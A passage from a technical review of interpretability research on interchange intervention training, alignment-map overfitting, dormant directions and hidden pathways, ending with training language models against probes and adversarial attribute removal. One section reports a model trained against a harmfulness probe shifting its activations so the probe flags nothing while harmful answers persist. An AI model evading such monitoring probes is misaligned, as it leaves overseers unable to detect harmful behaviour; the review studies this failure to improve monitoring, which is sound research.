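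The set also contains fewer distinct circuits than networks. Of the 84 InterpBench networks that Tan and colleagues considered, one was defective and 48 had the same circuit as one of eight others. Many of the added tasks apply a single function, such as the square, cube or sine, to each number in a list, and the same arrangement of parts can work for all of them.

### Several tasks in one network

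Each InterpBench network performs one task, while a language model uses the same parts for many. Anders moved closer to the language model case by training networks in which several circuits share an MLP block. He built high-level models for four tasks: checking whether brackets balance, checking whether open brackets outnumber closed ones, removing consecutive duplicates, and removing any token that has appeared before. A token at the start of the input specifies the task, and one attention head is assigned to read it.

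If the base asks about brackets and the source contains letters, swapping the task can leave the high-level model with tokens it has no rule for. Anders replaced these with random tokens from the right vocabulary so that every swap has a label, but some of those labels are for situations the original tasks didn't define.

He hoped the shared blocks would contain neurons that each respond to unrelated things, as neurons in language models often do, but he ran out of time to check. He also kept the attention heads separate, so the experiment doesn't show whether SIIT can install two circuits in the same head.

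Anders noticed another problem with using such networks to judge interpretability tools. If a tool doesn't find the features that the high-level model predicts, the tool may have failed, or SIIT may not have produced the intended mechanism. More tests of the network would help show which, but the number of possible tests grows quickly with the number of parts. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, which makes about $10^{47}$ combinations of parts to swap. Training can sample these combinations at random, but almost all of them remain untested. Gupta now considers the method elegant but useless, partly because it took so long to get working even on Tracr's small programs.

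## Ways to pass an intervention test without the claimed mechanism

Even without unmapped parts, a high IIA can mislead if the alignment map does some of the computing itself, or if a swap puts the network into a state where it works differently from usual. Researchers raised both problems while studying networks that had not been trained on interventions. The problems take a different form in IIT because it fixes the map and trains the network.

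### Alignment maps without limits

DAS rotates the activations before swapping, which allows more freedom than a map onto groups of neurons. In principle, the map could be any invertible function of the activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if any such function is allowed, almost any high-level model fits almost any network.

Their theorem makes five assumptions:

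- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
- No two inputs give the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the high-level variables.
- The network solves the task.

If all five hold, some map makes every interchange intervention succeed.

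Such a map can work roughly like a lookup table. Each input has its own activations, so the map can identify the input and write the value of each high-level variable into a separate coordinate. A swap then combines coordinates from two inputs, usually in a way that no real input does. The map can translate this new combination into any unused activations, including ones that make the later layers produce the predicted answer. The map then performs the high-level model's computation, and the network only needs to have some activations that produce each answer.

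Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem doesn't show that such a map can be learned from limited data, so they trained some, using neural networks that can be run backwards. In one task, a small network receives four objects and has to classify whether the first two match in the same way as the last two (both pairs equal, or both unequal). A high-level model that checks each pair separately had close to perfect IIA at every layer with these more flexible maps, whereas with rotations its IIA fell substantially at the third layer. Even on networks with random weights, the most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80 percent.

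The results were more extreme for language models. The task was to complete sentences with the right name, as one of the InterpBench networks does, and the high-level model had one variable for the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues tested four models from the open Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million weights. Only the two largest learned the task, but the maps reached 100 percent IIA on all four before any training, when the weights were random.

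A language model with random weights can't work out which name is right, so the map must have supplied the missing computation. Testing on new pairs did not reveal this, since these scores already came from held-out data, but IIA was low when the training and test sentences had no names in common.

Restricting maps to rotations helps but is not a complete solution. On the largest model, an eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. The IIA of rotations followed the model's accuracy much more closely. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) uses only linear maps for this reason. However, the IIA of rotations sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so the rotations may also have learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify their inclination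 towards linear maps, and some concepts may be encoded in ways that no rotation can isolate.

IIT avoids this problem if researchers choose groups of neurons in advance, because copying numbers from one run to another can't solve the task. But IIT trains the network's weights while the map stays fixed, so the network can overfit to the training swaps, just as a map can when researchers fit it to a fixed network. The digit network trained on untyped swaps had overfitted in this way. Training the network together with a flexible map would allow both kinds of overfitting.

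The difference affects which checks are useful. A high score on a random network shows that a map is too flexible. This control is of little use for IIT with a fixed map, because a random network should fail and training is supposed to change that. After IIT, whatever makes the swaps succeed is in the network's own weights, but the network may not use it when nothing is being swapped.

### Dormant directions

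A rotation is far less flexible than a lookup table, but a swap along a learned direction can still give a misleading result. Suppose a layer has an activation $a$ that is 0 or 1 depending on the input, and an activation $d$ that is always 0. The later layers output $d$ and never use $a$, so the output is 0 for every input.

Take a base with activations (0, 0) and a source with (1, 0), and swap along the diagonal, whose unit vector is $v=(1/\sqrt2,\,1/\sqrt2)$. The base's position along the diagonal is 0 and the source's is $1/\sqrt2$. Giving the base the source's position produces

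$$(0,0)+\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt2},\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)=(0.5,\;0.5)$$

The diagonal swap moves the output from 0 to 0.5, while swapping $a$ alone, $d$ alone or both together leaves it at 0. It changes the output by turning a difference in $a$ into a change in $d$, giving $d$ a value that no input produces. Someone who saw only this swap might wrongly conclude that the network uses the information in $a$.

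Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call a direction like $a$ causally disconnected, because no value along it affects the output. They call a direction like $d$ dormant, because swaps between real inputs barely affect the output along it, although other values could. Their own example is a network that copies its input $x$:

$$h=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad \text{output}=2h_2+h_3=x$$

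If the base is 1 and the source is 5, swapping $h_3$ changes the output to 5. Swapping along the diagonal between $h_1$ and $h_2$ gives the activations (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5. Both swaps have perfect IIA, but on ordinary inputs only $h_3$ carries the number to the output.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 small. The task was again to complete a sentence with the right name, and the variable was whether the repeated name came first or second. They used DAS to find one direction for this variable in an MLP block and another in the residual stream, the running sum of the outputs of earlier layers. The MLP block has 3,072 activations but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space are disconnected from its output. Earlier work had found that this block contributes little to the task.

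The table gives two percentages for each swap. One is the average reduction in the model's preference for the right name, and a value above 100 means the model preferred the wrong name on average after the swap. The other is the share of answers that changed to the wrong name, which is the intended effect. For the residual stream, the "disconnected part" is an approximation based on the three attention heads that do most of the later computation.

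| What they swapped | MLP block, preference reduced | MLP block, answers changed | Residual stream, preference reduced | Residual stream, answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7 | 4.2 | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| All activations there | −8 | 0.0 | 123.6 | 54.8 |

In the MLP block, removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect. Swapping in the whole block's activations from a real input made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The residual stream passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP block's weights with random numbers.

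Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling such directions illusions. They regard these directions as facts about the geometry of a network's representations, and they argue that the check would also reject good explanations. Both sides accept $h_3$ as the real direction in the copying network, but when Wu, Geiger and colleagues removed its disconnected part, the swap from 1 to 5 raised the output only to 1.8, 20 percent of the original effect.

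This calculation leaves the remaining direction shorter than length 1. Rescaling it restores the full effect, contrary to a footnote in the reply, but rescaling also restores the full effect of the misleading diagonal. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40 percent of its effect, twice as much as $h_3$. So the check can't identify the real direction in this network, with or without rescaling, because the network has only one output number and only one direction affects it. The result therefore doesn't carry over to an MLP block with 768 outputs. Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in their small example, since rotating the hidden layer can exchange the roles of the directions.

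Another objection is that the MLP direction never passed the test. Intervening on it changed 4.2 percent of answers in a model that gets 91.6 percent of these sentences right, which Wu and colleagues read as a failure to find relevant structure. They point out that a change in preference can look large without affecting any answer. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference measure falls by about half. In defense of the measure, Makelov and colleagues argue that several components often share a signal, and that three components with effects of this size could together change the answer.

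I think the reply is right about the GPT-2 experiment as evidence on IIA. The experiment shows that a dormant direction can shift a model's confidence, but someone who required a high IIA would have rejected that direction. Makelov and colleagues found a stronger effect in GPT-2 XL, where swaps along learned directions could change which fact the model recalled, for example making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Removing the disconnected part of each direction eliminated the effect. But they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction supports only a trivial high-level model, one that returns the source's answer, and that the direction would probably fail on other facts.

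The diagonal swap depends on mixing neurons. IIT usually swaps whole groups of neurons, and no such swap would have changed the output in the two-number layer. If researchers train with swaps along directions instead, they can repeat Makelov and colleagues' control, which swaps all the activations at the site.

### States that no input produces

Swapping whole groups of neurons can still create states that no input produces, as Geiger and colleagues noted when they introduced IIT. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies how far such states are from natural ones and when the difference matters.

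The paper's example has two activations whose natural values fill a disc of radius 1 around zero. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0), swapping the first activation gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre. The paper proves that some of the possible swaps will leave the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes. In such a box, the two activations vary independently, so every combination already occurs.

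In real networks, three kinds of intervention produced activations that were further from natural activations than natural activations were from each other. The interventions were DAS, adding the average difference between two classes, and replacing activations with approximations built from a small set of learned features. The measure was the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another.

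A large distance isn't necessarily a problem. If the later layers ignore the difference, the output is what it would have been anyway. The harmful cases involve what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, meaning parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs but affect the output after an intervention. In their example, a network with three hidden neurons separates class A from class B, and the researcher adds the average difference between the classes to turn B into A. There are two B inputs, and the intervention changes the answer for both. On one of them, it does so only by activating a neuron that is silent for every natural input of either class. The predicted answer appears, but the network never recognises A in that way. (On the other, it activates a neuron that a real A input also uses.)

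The hidden pathway can also have effects that appear only under some conditions. Grant and colleagues add a third possible answer, C, and a number from elsewhere in the input, which they call the context. With the silent neuron active, the network still answers A when the context is below 0.75, but at 0.9 it answers C, which no natural input produces at that value. A test limited to contexts below 0.75 would have missed this.

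As a partial remedy, they add a loss that keeps the intervened activations close to natural ones. It compares the activations after a swap with the average over real inputs that have the high-level variable values the swap is supposed to produce. On the Alpaca price task, a small weight on this loss reduced the distance between intervened and natural activations without reducing IIA. In an artificial task with ten classes, a version that compares one variable at a time reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99 percent. This version also gave higher IIA when they fitted the map on one group of classes and tested it on another. Over 30 runs, distance explained 73 percent of the variation in IIA on the new classes.

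Grant and colleagues caution that smaller distances don't guarantee the absence of hidden pathways. They also used the loss to choose maps for networks that were already trained, so any hidden pathway that gives the predicted answer in those networks does so by accident. IIT rewards the network for giving the predicted answer on swapped states, so the training could build such a pathway.

### A network with a second copy

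In this constructed example of a network that IIT could produce, the task is to add $x$ and $y$. The high-level model stores $x$ in a variable $V$ and then adds $y$, and the map assigns $V$ to a site $s$. The network stores $x$ at both $s$ and an unmapped site $c$. A later block compares the two values and adds $y$ to the one from $c$ if they agree, or to the one from $s$ if they disagree.

The two sites agree on every real input, so the network takes its answer from the copy. It uses the tested site only when someone has intervened. Here are the possible swaps for a base with $x=2$ and $y=1$ and a source with $x=5$.

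| Swap | $s$ | $c$ | Site used | Output | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | $c$ | 3 | 3 |
| $s$ only | 5 | 2 | $s$ | 6 | 6 |
| $c$ only | 2 | 5 | $s$ | 3 | 3 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | $c$ | 6 | 6 |

All of them pass, including the swap of the unmapped copy that SIIT would perform. No other pair of inputs would expose the copy any better, because the output is $s+y$ whatever the two sites contain. Setting $s$ to zero or steering it would not help either.

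To find the second route, we have to intervene inside the block. Suppose the comparison still receives $c=2$, but the final addition receives $c=5$. The sites still agree in the comparison, so the block uses the number from $c$ and outputs 6. We haven't changed $V$, so the output should have stayed at 3. When we instead send 5 only along the connection from $s$ to the final addition, the output stays at 3, although it should become 6 if the addition takes its number from $s$.

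If the network stored the result of the comparison in a separate unmapped part, a coarser test would be enough. That part indicates agreement on any real source, so swapping it together with $c$ would change the output to 6. This is another reason to swap several unmapped parts at once, as Anders did. Researchers could also look for neurons that are active during swaps but inactive on all real inputs, as Grant and colleagues suggest.

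The exact comparison works for any numbers, but a trained network might learn a rougher one. Suppose training uses whole numbers from 0 to 5, and the block treats the sites as different only when they are at least 0.5 apart. Different whole numbers are at least 1 apart, so every training swap passes. Some swaps fail when the test uses numbers from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.1. If the base has $x=2$ and the source has $x=2.3$, swapping $s$ has no effect, because the block treats 2 and 2.3 as equal and uses the copy. The output is 3 when it should be 3.3. Of the 2,601 ordered pairs of these numbers, 388 fail, so IIA falls to about 85 percent. The ordinary answers are all still correct, because the two sites always agree when nothing is swapped.

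Some second routes avoid this weakness. A block that computes $c+(s-c)+y$ gets the number from $c$ and adds any difference between $s$ and $c$, which works for all values. But the two copies of $c$ cancel, and if the block computes the sum in a single linear step, there may be no separate route to find. Wu and colleagues make a similar point about $x-x+x$, which we can describe as copying $x$ in two different ways.

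Nobody appears to have found a compare-and-choose mechanism like this in a network trained with IIT. It is more complicated than using $s$ directly, which is a reason to expect that training won't produce it. But if a network already relied on $c$ before IIT, adding an exception might be easier than rebuilding its later layers. Something similar occurs in language models without intervention training. Makelov and colleagues cite earlier work on backup components, which are normally inactive and take over when researchers remove another component.

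Whether the high-level model correctly describes the network with the exact comparison depends on how much detail the model includes. If it specifies only that the number at $s$ determines the answer, it is correct, and we can control the output by editing $s$. If it also specifies that the final addition takes its number from $s$, it is wrong for every real input. Someone who believed the more detailed version might remove the connection from $c$ to the final addition as unnecessary. The network would then pass a test that swaps $s$ between inputs with different values of $x$, but without a swap it would output $y$ instead of $x+y$.

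## Applied studies of intervention training

On the first benchmarks, researchers could write a correct high-level model and use it to label every swap. Practical tasks rarely have such a model, so in later studies researchers took the labels from a larger network, human editors, spelling rules, a medical simulator or the classifier they wanted to explain. Several of these studies measured success mainly by task accuracy.

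Better accuracy is weak evidence of structure, because interchange intervention training (IIT) can improve accuracy in other ways. Every swap gives the network another labelled example, and the extra loss usually means more training. Mixing activations from two inputs also disturbs the network, which can act as regularisation by keeping it from fitting accidents of its training data. To attribute the improvement to structure, a study needs a comparison network that gets the same extra examples, training and disturbance without the structure, and a test on swaps not used in training.

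### Copying a larger network

*Causal Distillation for Language Models* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2021) used IIT for distillation, which trains a small student network to imitate a large teacher. The teacher was the 12-layer BERT, and the main student had six layers. Both had to fill in missing words. In one example, the base is "I ate some ___" and the source is "The water ___ solid". Training swaps activations from the source into the base at matching layers of both networks, and the student learns to give the teacher's answer after the swap.

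The teacher therefore serves as the high-level model, but it has no named variables. Even passing every swap would show only that the student works like the teacher, whose own procedure remains unexplained.

Adding this loss to ordinary distillation lowered the student's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts words, from 15.69 to 13.45 in the best version. Its average score on GLUE, a set of language tasks, rose from 75.80 to 77.14. Wu and colleagues report only task scores like these and do not report IIA on new text, so they infer the structure from the student's performance.

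The GLUE results give a reason for doubt, because the gain hardly depended on which student layers were matched to which teacher layers. One alignment map covered every student layer, another matched only the middle layers, and a third matched two of the student's early layers to two near the top of the teacher. The GLUE scores were 76.67, 76.71 and 76.80, though perplexity was better with the full map. Training a student with randomly matched layers would show how much of the gain depends on a sensible map.

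### Predicting the effect of an edited review

Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) used stronger controls in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*. They studied how a classifier that gives restaurant reviews one to five stars would respond if, say, the service had been bad. They used reviews that people had edited to change one of four concepts: food, service, noise or ambiance.

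Researchers trained a copy of the classifier, called a proxy, and assigned each concept its own block of activations. In the BERT version, each block had 192 numbers in the tenth layer. To simulate bad service in a review, they replaced its service block with the one from another review that had bad service. They trained the proxy to match the original classifier's rating of the same review with its text edited to describe bad service. At test time, they made these swaps on unseen reviews and compared the proxy's predicted change in rating with the actual change in the original classifier's rating.

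The proxy's error was 0.45, compared with 0.74 for the best earlier method. Two comparisons help to explain the gain:

- **Extra data.** A method that first predicts the four concepts and then computes the rating from them barely improved when it also received the edited reviews, from 0.74 to 0.73. Wu and colleagues conclude that the extra data was probably not the main cause. But this method describes each review by only four concept values, which may have left it unable to benefit from more data.
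- **No internal swaps.** Another proxy learned from the same edited reviews, but an extra token in its input told it which concept to change. Its error was also 0.45. Training on the effects of edits was therefore enough for accurate predictions, and the assigned blocks were not needed.

The blocks still seem to have acquired their intended roles. Wu and colleagues trained one version with only the swap loss and another with only a probe loss, then traced which words affected the rating through each block. In a review that complained of loud music, "loud" stood out in the noise block only in the swap-trained version. However, that version also wrongly linked "delicious" to service, and the check covers only one sentence. The result agrees with the earlier comparisons, in which a probe loss often made a variable readable without making the network use it.

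The proxy rated ordinary reviews about as well as the original classifier did. Here IIT appears to have changed the structure without improving accuracy on the task. The input-token proxy shows that accurate predictions about edits do not require that structure.

### Characters inside tokens

A language model receives "kitten" as one or a few tokens, so its input doesn't separate the letters. In *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried to train T5-small, a language model with 60 million weights, to represent individual letters. Their high-level models have one variable per character, and the map assigns each variable to a block of 16 numbers in the first layer.

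The swaps are typed, as in the digit task, so a character can move to a different position. In a string-reversal task with base "abc" and source "def", putting the source's first character in the base's third position should change the answer from "cba" to "dba".

The table gives the percentage of answers that were entirely correct. "Unseen" means that the tokens did not occur in training for the task. The last column is for a version of T5 that receives its input one character at a time.

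| Task | Standard, seen | IIT, seen | Standard, unseen | IIT, unseen | Character input, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | 49.29 | 59.72 | 0.25 | 28.01 | 17.94 |
| Convert units | 86.84 | 95.02 | 65.00 | 67.65 | 79.08 |
| Unscramble a word | 97.80 | 98.97 | 2.91 | 72.63 | 72.96 |
| Correct spelling | 69.29 | 77.02 | 63.21 | 63.91 | 82.08 |

The increase on unscrambling, from 2.91 to 72.63 percent, comes from an unequal comparison. To handle an unseen token such as "stressed", Huang and colleagues gave the IIT network other tokens as placeholders, then overwrote the character blocks with the average activations for s, t, r and so on, taken from 2,000 training examples. In effect, they spelled the word out for the network. The standard network had to work out the spelling by itself. The version with character input is a fairer comparison, and it did about as well as the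 IIT network.

However, this result is valuable as a test of structure. Training copied characters from individual inputs, whereas the test wrote in averages and combined them into new words. The network could use these blocks to unscramble most words, so the blocks do control the letters it works with. Huang and colleagues don't report IIA. Their other evidence is a set of plots in which activations for the same letter form clusters, and like a probe, these plots show only that the information is present.

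Reversal worked much less well, possibly because the network had trouble writing the answer. When it produced its output one character at a time, IIT reached 87.72 percent on unseen tokens.

The cause of the gains on seen tokens is less clear. Huang and colleagues generated five to ten times as many swaps as there were training examples, and IIT took about 2.5 times as long as standard training. They report no control network trained on the same extra strings without swaps. For tasks that need a dictionary, however, they kept a swap only if the resulting string was already in the training set. New strings therefore can't explain the gain of nearly eight points on spelling, but longer training or regularisation could.

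### Explanations of a classifier's answers

In *CAuSE*, Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, GPT-2 small, to explain the answers of classifiers that take both an image and text. In these classifiers, an encoder turns the input into a list of numbers, and a small network called the head turns them into an answer. They froze the classifier and gave the encoder's numbers to GPT-2, which wrote an explanation. A second head then had to recover the classifier's answer from GPT-2's output.

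The original head is the high-level model, and each of its neurons maps to the same neuron in the second head. Training swaps a random 20 percent of the neurons in both heads and makes the heads' outputs agree. An additional loss makes the heads' weights similar.

This arrangement makes the heads easy to align, but their alignment shows little about the written explanation. Two heads with identical weights and inputs respond identically to every swap, whatever the weights compute. The second head also receives GPT-2's scores for every word in its vocabulary, including words that GPT-2 doesn't write. The scores could therefore carry the classifier's answer while the written explanation gives an unrelated reason. After training, only the part that writes the explanation is used.

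To test the explainer, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues changed the encoder's numbers until the classifier gave a different answer, then checked whether the explainer's answer changed in the same way. Training did not include this kind of intervention. Adding the IIT and weight losses improved the combined score in 10 of 12 settings, with changes ranging from a gain of 42 points to a loss of 20. They added both losses at the same time and used one random seed, so the results don't isolate the effect of IIT. The test also doesn't check whether the explainer and classifier reach their answers for the same reasons.

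In one example, the classifier labelled a picture as a storm, and the explanation was "yes because it is black and white". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues suggest that this exposes a shortcut. Running the classifier on the same picture in colour would test this directly.

### Larger language models

The largest network trained in the studies above is the CAuSE explainer, with about 450 million trained weights. Some 2026 work on large language models uses swaps for a different purpose. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) swaps part of the activations between prompts that have some feature and prompts that lack it, to train a map from the activations to new coordinates rather than the language model itself. Muratore and Mathis similarly search for a subspace that carries a concept. These methods may find structure that is already present, or a flexible map may supply some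 of it, as happened with the random networks that Sutter and colleagues tested. Neither result would show that IIT can restructure a large model.

### Physiology as the high-level model

The high-level model is most open to question in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (Esponera and Cinà, 2025), which trains a network to predict blood glucose after breakfast in people with type 1 diabetes. The high-level model comes from a simulator that US regulators accept as a substitute for some preclinical trials. The model has 13 variables, such as the glucose in the stomach and the insulin in the liver. The network has one module for each variable, and the modules are connected according to the simulator's causal graph.

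The simulator advances in small time steps, while the network predicts the final value directly. Removing the time steps created loops in which, for example, glucose in the blood and glucose in other tissues depended on each other. Esponera and Cinà deleted terms from the equations to break these loops, and acknowledge that the altered simulator no longer fully reflects how patients' glucose behaves.

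With this altered model, IIT lowered the mean squared error at 30 minutes from 301.47 to 255.60. The standard deviations over ten seeds were 118 and 64, and there were no significance tests. The patients were virtual too, so the lower error means closer agreement with a simulator.

Esponera and Cinà checked swaps between test patients. For one seed, the typical error after a swap was between about 1 and 2.5 milligrams per decilitre, depending on the module and the time. But they give no such figures for a network trained without IIT. Most modules also had almost identical errors, which could happen if swapping them barely affected the output. The ordinary error at 30 minutes was about 16, far above the error after swaps, so the two figures may be on different scales.

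The most useful control is a network whose modules are not connected to each other, so it cannot pass information along the simulator's graph. The table gives mean squared errors with the original simulator.

| Network | Training | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected modules | Standard | 379.01 | 1,710.04 | 2,033.94 |
| Connected modules | IIT | 359.31 | 1,563.24 | 1,756.24 |
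| Unconnected modules | Standard | 185.30 | 1,359.00 | 3,696.86 |
| Unconnected modules | IIT | 149.79 | 1,301.95 | 1,682.48 |

IIT also lowered the average error of the unconnected network. When both networks were trained with IIT, the unconnected one did better at all three time points. At 120 minutes, its results varied enormously between seeds without IIT and were much more consistent with it, which looks like regularisation. The connected network may still have benefited from structure, but these results show that lower error is not evidence of the intended structure.

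### When the high-level model is wrong

Esponera and Cinà state that IIT will align a network with a flawed causal model if researchers supply one. This high-level model provides the labels for the swaps, so a lower loss means the network agrees with it more closely, whether or not the model is right.

*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) observes that researchers can either test a causal model they have supplied or impose it, and the difference matters when the model is wrong. When Wu, Geiger and colleagues tested the midpoint model on Alpaca, its low IIA was evidence against it as an account of that network. If they had instead trained a network to follow the midpoint model, a high IIA would have shown only that the training worked. It would not have shown that the midpoint model described the task better than the two-check model, since both always give the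 same answers without interventions.

Some wrong models also pass every ordinary test that researchers happen to run. In the simplified digit task, colour and shape gave the same answers on the training images. IIT with a high-level model based on colour could therefore produce a network with perfect accuracy and perfect IIA on those images, but the network would fail on images where colour and shape gave different answers. Its structure would be real, in the sense that swaps had the predicted effects, but wrong for the task.

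Real measurements can reveal an error, but the two losses may then pull in different directions. Esponera and Cinà gave the swap loss a weight of 0.75 and the ordinary loss a weight of 0.25. Suppose that the ordinary loss used real readings, and that for one kind of patient the simulator predicts 180 while the true value is 140. If the network had to give the same answer $y$ in both cases, training would minimise

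$$0.75(y-180)^2+0.25(y-140)^2$$

which is lowest at $y=170$. The network would move three quarters of the way towards the simulator's mistake. A more flexible network might avoid the compromise by answering 140 normally and following the simulator only during swaps. It would then be accurate and pass the intervention test, but the imposed model would not describe how it handles real patients.

Huang and colleagues warn that IIT is likely to amplify biases in the high-level model, though they did not test this. Esponera and Cinà suggest deliberately adding incorrect knowledge in future work. For instance, one could reverse the effect of insulin in the simulator, train one network on the original simulator and one on the reversed version, and compare them on readings from real patients. If both networks passed their own swap tests equally well, only the patients' readings would show which simulator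 was wrong.

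## Supervised training on probe readings

Training a network with a probe requires labels for only one concept, whereas IIT requires a causal model of the whole task. This makes probe training much easier to apply to language models, but a probe also constrains the network less. Researchers can add the probe's reading to the loss or use it to rank training examples. With ranking, the network learns from the preferred text, and no gradient passes through the probe.

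### Why moving the activations is cheap

A linear probe multiplies a layer's activations $h$ by a list of weights $w$ and adds a constant $b$. The result is the reading $r=w\cdot h+b$, which the logistic function converts to a probability $p$. Suppose the probe detects toxic text and training adds $\lambda p$ to the ordinary loss. The gradient of this penalty with respect to the activations is

$$\frac{\partial(\lambda p)}{\partial h}=\lambda\,p(1-p)\,w$$

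Since $\lambda p(1-p)$ is always positive, the penalty pushes the activations for every input in the same direction, $-w$. It doesn't directly affect information stored at right angles to $w$, even if later layers rely on that information.

A made-up layer with two activations shows what can follow. Let $t$ be 1 when the network is about to write something toxic and 0 otherwise, and let

$$h_1=c+ut,\qquad h_2=2t$$

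with $c=0$ and $u=1$ at the start. Later layers write toxic text whenever $h_2$ is above 1, and they ignore $h_1$. The probe reads only $h_1$, with $r=h_1-0.5$, and it is right every time.

In one training step on a toxic and a non-toxic example, with $\lambda=1$, the probe's probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38, and $p(1-p)$ is about 0.235 for both. Changing $c$ affects both examples, so its gradient is 0.47. Changing $u$ affects only the toxic one, so its gradient is 0.235. Training therefore lowers the constant $c$ twice as fast as $u$, the weight that encodes the concept, and does not change $h_2$. The table compares three possible outcomes of training.

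| Change | Toxic activations | Non-toxic activations | Readings (toxic, non-toxic) | Toxic text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2) | (0, 0) | 0.5, −0.5 | Yes |
| Lower $c$ to −0.6 | (0.4, 2) | (−0.6, 0) | −0.1, −1.1 | Yes |
| Lower $u$ to 0 | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | −0.5, −0.5 | Yes |
| Remove $t$ from both | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | −0.5, −0.5 | No |

After any of these changes, the frozen probe flags nothing. If only $c$ has changed, the probe still gives toxic examples higher readings than non-toxic ones, so its AUROC is still 1 and a new threshold would fix it. If $u$ is zero, the frozen probe is useless, but a new probe trained on $h_2$ can still detect the concept.

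Only the last change is the intended one, and it may raise the ordinary loss if the training text is itself toxic, because the network needs $h_2$ to predict that text. Shifting $h_1$ by a constant doesn't raise the ordinary loss here, and if later layers did use $h_1$, they could cancel the shift with constants of their own. But training won't necessarily produce such a shift. When $w$ overlaps with the directions that later layers use, pushing against it can change the network's behaviour too.

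*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports this kind of shift in a real language model, a version of Llama 3 8B modified to remove its tendency to refuse requests. The researchers trained it against a frozen probe for harmful text. The probe loss fell to zero, but the harmfulness of the model's answers stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Within the first five training steps, the activations for harmful and benign answers had shifted together across the probe's boundary but were still separable.

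### Adversarial removal

Researchers ran into this problem years earlier, when they tried to remove demographic information from text classifiers. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained networks on tweets to predict either the sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user. At the same time, a second classifier, the adversary, learned to predict the author's race, gender or age from the network's activations. A gradient-reversal layer between the two flips the sign of the adversary's gradient before it reaches the network, so the adversary's weights change to improve its predictions while the network's weights change to make them worse.

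The adversary's accuracy fell to about 50 percent, which is chance on this balanced data. Elazar and Goldberg then stopped training the network and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same data. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| Task and attribute | Fresh classifier, no adversarial training | Fresh classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
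| Mention, race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mention, gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mention, age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

Adversarial training had removed some of the information, but much less than the adversary's own score suggested. A likely reason for the gap is that the network only had to defeat the adversary as it was at each moment of training. Overfitting to the training tweets doesn't explain it, because fresh classifiers also reached 58 to 64 percent on those tweets. Using five adversaries with different starting weights lowered the recovery of race in the sentiment task to 54.8 percent. With ten, the network could no longer learn its main task, and no setting worked best on every task.

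A follow-up that Elazar co-wrote, *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019), weakened part of this result. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues tested the fresh classifiers for gender and age on other tweets, blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts. Most scores were close to 50 percent, and the same was true for networks without adversarial training. One classifier predicted age with 67.9 percent accuracy on the original dataset but only 50.6 percent on blogs. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the classifiers had mostly learned accidental patterns in one sample. They did not retest race, which Elazar and Goldberg's classifier had predicted with 59.7 percent accuracy on 166,000 unseen tweets. A fresh probe therefore needs a test on data from a different source before its success counts as recovery of the concept.

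The basic pattern has also appeared outside text. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports that a classifier fitted after adversarial training could still recover the unwanted attributes, though usually less accurately than before.

Other researchers later tried to erase a concept by fitting a linear probe, deleting its direction from the activations and repeating. *BLIND* (2022) says that these methods dealt with leaked attributes better than adversarial training. But *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proved that the probes used in both approaches can put weight on features of the main task, even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. This happens when the task features help separate the cases closest to the probe's boundary. Deleting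 the probe's direction then damages the task features, and repeated deletion can eventually destroy all the information in the layer.

Their example of adversarial failure also has two dimensions, one for a person's profession (the main task) and one for gender. The network must compress the two into a single number. Two ways of doing this classify profession perfectly and leave the gender adversary at 50 percent accuracy. One uses only the profession feature, and the other mixes in some gender. The mixture separates the professions by a wider margin, so training selects it, and the final classifier uses gender even though the adversary does no better than chance.

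### Concept scores that carry more than the concept

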